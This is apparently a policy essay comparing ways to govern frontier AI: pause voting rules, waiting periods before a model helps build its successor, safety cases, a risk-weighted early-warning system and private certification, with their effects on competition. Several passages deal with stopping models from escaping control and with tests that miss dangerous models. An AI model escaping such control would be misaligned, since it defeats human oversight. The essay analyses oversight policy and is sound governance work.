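Requiring unanimity is the safest rule, but it blocks almost half of the safe restarts. If developers could reapply every six months, unanimity would add about six months to the average wait. A leader with large profits could withstand that delay more easily than a follower, so an extremely cautious rule would also hurt competition. A majority of three or five bodies approves fewer unsafe restarts and rejects fewer safe ones than a single body does.

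The gain depends on the bodies being independent. If the same government appoints all three, or they all rely on one company's data, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and in the worst case they will be no better than a single body. Different funding, staff and evaluators would matter more than the number of votes.

The same arithmetic applies to starting a pause. If each body recognises a real emergency 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, requiring all three to agree would miss almost half of the emergencies. Letting any one of them act would catch nearly all, but would also cause many unnecessary pauses. Under Buterin's switch, any one body can stop the chips by refusing to sign, but all three must sign to restart them, so a single stubborn or hostile body could keep the world's AI switched off.

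A law could separate the decision to start a pause from the decision to extend or end it. Any one of three bodies might order a 30-day stop, which is long enough to investigate a dangerous model but too short to ruin most companies behind the leader. Two of the three would have to agree to extend the stop or approve a restart. After ordering a stop, a body would need a second body's consent to order another within the same year, so that it couldn't use repeated stops to hold one company back. These numbers are illustrative, and a very fast-moving danger might need a longer first stop.

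Such voting rules would work less well between great powers, because a state that loses a vote can leave. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw on three months' notice. If the United States wanted to resume and China voted against it, the dispute would probably end the agreement rather than extend the pause. In practice, either country could end the pause alone, whatever the voting rules. Smaller countries could not, unless they controlled something the larger ones needed, as the Netherlands and Taiwan do.

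## Could other measures bring the safety benefit with less concentration?

A government could gain time for safety work without stopping training for years. It could slow development, require approval for each new step, tighten the rules when risk builds up across the industry, or license private bodies to certify developers. Under all four measures, trailing developers could keep training new models and might catch up. But these measures would usually gain much less time than a three-year pause, and most depend on tests that could miss a dangerous model.

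### A waiting period for self-improvement

Amodei offers his November outline for a law as a way to slow down without stopping. Besides admitting embedded evaluators, frontier companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two further measures. A much more capable model would be barred from helping to build its successor for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend this period. The agency would also set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety.

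The wait targets recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. People would have time to study a new model before it helped design the next one. But a 90-day wait doesn't delay the next model by 90 days, because researchers can carry on with the old model in the meantime. If w is the length of the wait, and research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then

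delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait slows development only a little while AI gives researchers modest help, and slows it most when AI does nearly all the work. That suits its purpose, but it also means the wait wouldn't slow the industry much today. METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article is partisan, and it also notes that Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Several generations of models contributed to the doubling in speed that METR found, so each one probably added less than a factor of two.

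The proposed waits would gain only a modest amount of time, even at their upper limits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, and calls this optimistic. On that assumption, Anthropic's 14-day trial would gain at most 84 days in total, and the wait that Amodei wants in law would gain at most 12 to 18 months. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed waits too short and says that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams (2026).

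A waiting period could narrow a six-month gap between two companies or leave it unchanged, depending on which models have to wait. If the rule covers every frontier model, both companies lose the same time and the gap stays the same. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's trial does, the follower is exempt until it catches up. With a 90-day wait and models that double the speed of research, the follower would gain 45 days in each generation and catch up after four generations.

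A Chinese developer not bound by the law would gain in the same way. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so he would combine the law with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

Compliance is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as exempt safety work in its 14-day trial. Outsiders also never saw the original date for the training run that the company has delayed by at least six weeks. But Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real.

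Anthropic says the six-week delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A follower that kept training during the delay would cut a 26-week gap to about 20 weeks. That helps competition, but it is also why a company is unlikely to wait much longer alone.

Casar and Sanders object to slowing down instead of stopping. Sanders says someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the gas. Häggström imagines a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Both comparisons assume the driver won't see the edge in time. A modest slowdown could be enough if safety researchers can recognise a dangerous model before anyone builds it, but nobody can yet show that they can.

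### A limit on growth or a common ceiling?

During Amodei's wait, a developer could still build a bigger data centre and train a larger model with its existing tools. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a broader rule that caps how much a technology may advance in a given time. In the paper's economic model, developers learn both by scaling the technology up and by waiting, and they keep what they learn private. A regulator that doesn't know how developers learn or what they want gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit. This theoretical case for gradual limits doesn't settle which companies would benefit.

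Limiting the pace of AI progress could preserve the leader's advantage or shrink it, depending on whether the limit applies to each company's own progress or sets one ceiling for everyone. Suppose effective compute at the frontier would otherwise grow 14-fold a year, so that a follower six months behind has about 27% as much as the leader. If the law lets each developer improve on its own last model by threefold a year, the follower stays at 27% and matches each of the leader's new models more than 14 months late instead of six. If the law instead sets a common ceiling that starts at the leader's level and rises threefold a year, a follower that can keep growing at the old pace reaches it in about ten months.

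Amodei's capability thresholds would work more like a common ceiling. The leader would reach a threshold first and have to stop there until it met the safety requirements, while the follower closed the gap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability appear. Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds should be, though, so the stop could last a few days or several years.

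### Approval for each step

Carlsmith wants developers to make a safety case before each step, and he thinks it should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. Step-by-step approval covers more dangers than a waiting period because the developer has to explain why a model won't escape control, help criminals or be stolen. The time gained depends on how hard the case is to make. An easy step might wait a few weeks, and one that nobody can show to be safe would wait indefinitely.

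Suppose the leader needs nine months to make its case for the next model, and the follower starts making its own case six months after the leader does. If the follower also needs nine months, it gets approval six months after the leader, so the gap hasn't changed. If it can build on the leader's published safety work and needs only five months, it gets approval two months after the leader.

Drug regulation has a similar shortcut. Since 1984, American generic drug makers have been able to rely on the original manufacturer's safety trials if they show their product is equivalent. AI developers would find it harder to show equivalence, because two models with the same test scores can fail in different ways. A regulator could still accept a proven method of monitoring or securing a model without asking every company to prove it again.

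Under step-by-step approval, if no developer can make a convincing case that going further is safe, the leader has to wait at the limit. Followers can catch up during this conditional pause, provided that the steps they still have to take are clearly safe. Step-by-step approval is therefore better for competition than a low limit on all training, though it leaves more companies with frontier models.

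### How an open standard can shut followers out

A company can meet the standard and still go bankrupt while it waits for approval. If a follower spends $30 million a month on staff and rented chips, a five-month review costs it $150 million before it can sell the new model. The leader has income from its existing products. A deadline for decisions would help, but it would also pressure the regulator to approve a model it hasn't finished examining.

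These costs would fall only on the developers the law covers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework Anthropic published in June. The framework would cover developers that train with more than 10²⁵ operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is at most 4% of a covered company's revenue or 2% of its research budget. Most covered companies could afford that, and smaller ones would be exempt.

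HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, includes a criticism of sample legislation that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. The critic says the sample defines frontier models by the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use, and mentions no test of revenue or spending. If the sample does omit that test, the law could cover companies far behind the leaders. If the sample instead follows the June framework, the criticism would be much weaker.

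If today's frontier threshold stays fixed, it will also eventually cover smaller companies, and Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that they may be unable to comply. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models, as American law often does with banks and insurers. This would spare smaller competitors and could also cover the leaders' unreleased models. But a small company with very efficient methods could build a dangerous model without being subject to these rules.

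The leaders could also gain by writing the standard. It might require developers to monitor how people use their models. Anthropic can do that because customers send their requests to its servers, but Ball notes that developers of open-weight models often can't. They also can't guarantee that nobody will remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. Such a requirement has a real safety purpose, but it could exclude these competitors from the frontier.

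Industry may also write rules that are too weak. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models unless catastrophe was imminent. Amodei's outline is nearly the opposite, since he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. His essay is therefore a poor guide to what his company's lobbyists will support. Even a law that the leading developers praise would need the usual safeguards against regulatory capture.

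### Rules that tighten as risk builds up

A safety case for a single model can leave out a danger that many companies share. Mehta gives the example of a trick that defeats one company's safeguards and then works on similar systems elsewhere before anyone has finished reviewing it. After 2008, bank regulators added rules for risks that build up across many banks, and the early-warning system Mehta proposed in July 2026 would address the same kind of risk in developers' internal AI.

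The system has two layers. In one, company staff, outside testers and independent researchers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model is escaping control. A government coordinator passes each report to a group of experts in that kind of threat, who have already planned a response, such as isolating a network or cutting off access.

The other layer sets stricter controls for riskier systems, just as banks have to hold more capital against riskier loans. Mehta estimates how much harm a misbehaving model m could do with

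ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". C is the model's effective training compute, A measures how independently it can act, and R measures how many other systems and users it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Developers with high scores, or whose models behaved unreliably in safety tests, would face more testing, more outside audits and limits on how quickly they could roll out a system.

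If the leader's compute counts as 1 and its system is the most independent and the most widely used, its score is 1. A follower six months behind might have 27% of the compute, 80% of the independence and 10% of the reach. Its score would be 0.27 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.02, so it would face much lighter controls. Mehta would also put the strictest duties on "systemically important" developers and spare small and open-source projects most of the burden. A follower would have room to grow, but its duties would increase as it gained customers.

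The way testing is counted could also help smaller companies, because it rewards openness more than size. Mehta's illustrative weights count an hour of testing with full access to a model as a full hour, but an hour through an ordinary customer's connection as only 0.2. If the rule required 10,000 weighted hours from fully independent testers at $300 an hour, a company that gave them full access would pay $3 million, while one that gave only customer access would pay $15 million.

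The controls would tighten for the designated developers when AI capabilities advance unusually fast across the industry. A large follower could then face stricter rules because the leaders had sped up, even if its own models hadn't changed. A more serious problem for safety is that A and R wouldn't change if every company's AI became twice as independent at once, because Mehta measures them against the most advanced system. The dangerous-capability tests and other benchmarks that his index of progress also uses would have to detect the jump.

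Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, because neither of the American agencies he suggests as coordinators can force companies to report. The pilot could improve emergency response fairly soon, but it wouldn't provide a set amount of time for research. Even the full system would slow developers only as much as its controls required.

### Certificates from private bodies

Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. Under his plan, the government would license several private bodies to certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that earned it couldn't be sued in tort for harm customers caused by misusing their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

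The scheme mainly addresses fraud, cyberattacks and physical harm. A certifier could ask a company to hold back a risky model, but if the company disagreed, it could leave the scheme and accept the risk of lawsuits. The scheme therefore does not guarantee extra time for safety work.

If certification protects developers from lawsuits, it is worth most to those with many users. Suppose misuse claims cost developers an average of $1 per user each year, and certification costs $10 million a year. A leader with 100 million users would save $90 million a year by certifying. A follower with two million users would lose $8 million, so it might not certify, and customers might then prefer the certified leader. A small company could still value the protection as insurance, since one large claim could bankrupt it. Competition between certifiers might also bring the price down.

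Competition could also lower standards if developers chose the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged risky mortgages could shop around among the credit-rating agencies they paid. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would have to be strong, because the certificates would protect developers even when the certifiers had missed something.

Amodei thinks companies that comply with AI legislation should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He holds this view although his company could gain a lot from exchanging compliance for protection from liability. His approach would keep lawsuits as a check on careless developers, but developers behind the leaders would get no reward for meeting the standard beyond permission to continue.

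### Compared with a pause of several years

| Measure | Main danger it reduces | Time gained | Effect on the leader | Effect on a follower six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Recursive self-improvement | At most 60 to 90 days per generation | Loses some of its lead if only new frontier models wait | Gap stays the same or shrinks |
| Step-by-step approval | Any danger that the safety case covers | As long as the case takes | Waits first, but can afford it | Gap stays the same, or shrinks if safety work is shared |
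| Early-warning system | Faults that many companies share | No set amount | Faces the strictest controls | Has lighter duties until it grows |
| Private certification | Misuse by customers | Little or none | Gains most from protection against lawsuits | May not find it worthwhile to join |
| Three-year training pause | New models more dangerous than today's | Three years, if everyone complies | Keeps its income and customers | May catch up or be stuck, depending on the limit |

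The alternatives look best to someone who thinks development is manageable with better checks. They let competition continue, and a mistake in one rule does less damage to the market than three years without new entrants. But if researchers need years to understand the danger, a 90-day wait between generations is far too short. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the waits would gain about nine months over six generations, a quarter of what a three-year pause would gain.

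Step-by-step approval could bring more of the safety benefit, but only if the tests work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists can't yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would continue to act dangerously with official approval, Common Dreams reports. thezvi worries that a company could also satisfy a reporting rule without respecting its purpose, and notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework for California's law that is separate from its own policy.

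If a test catches 90% of dangerous models, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 47% chance of missing at least one of six. If three companies each submit six dangerous models, the chance rises to 85%. Keeping the frontier open to more developers therefore makes reliable tests more important. Having more developers could also improve the tests, if the companies had to share the faults they found.

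A pause doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody has to judge the first models trained after it ends. Researchers would have had more time to improve their tests, but fewer new models to try them on. A regulator could instead start with step-by-step approval and refuse to approve the next step while the tests were too weak. That would stop the leaders when the evidence justified it, and let followers keep working up to the last approved step. The regulator might not refuse when several rich companies were ready to proceed, and that is harder to predict than anything in the table.
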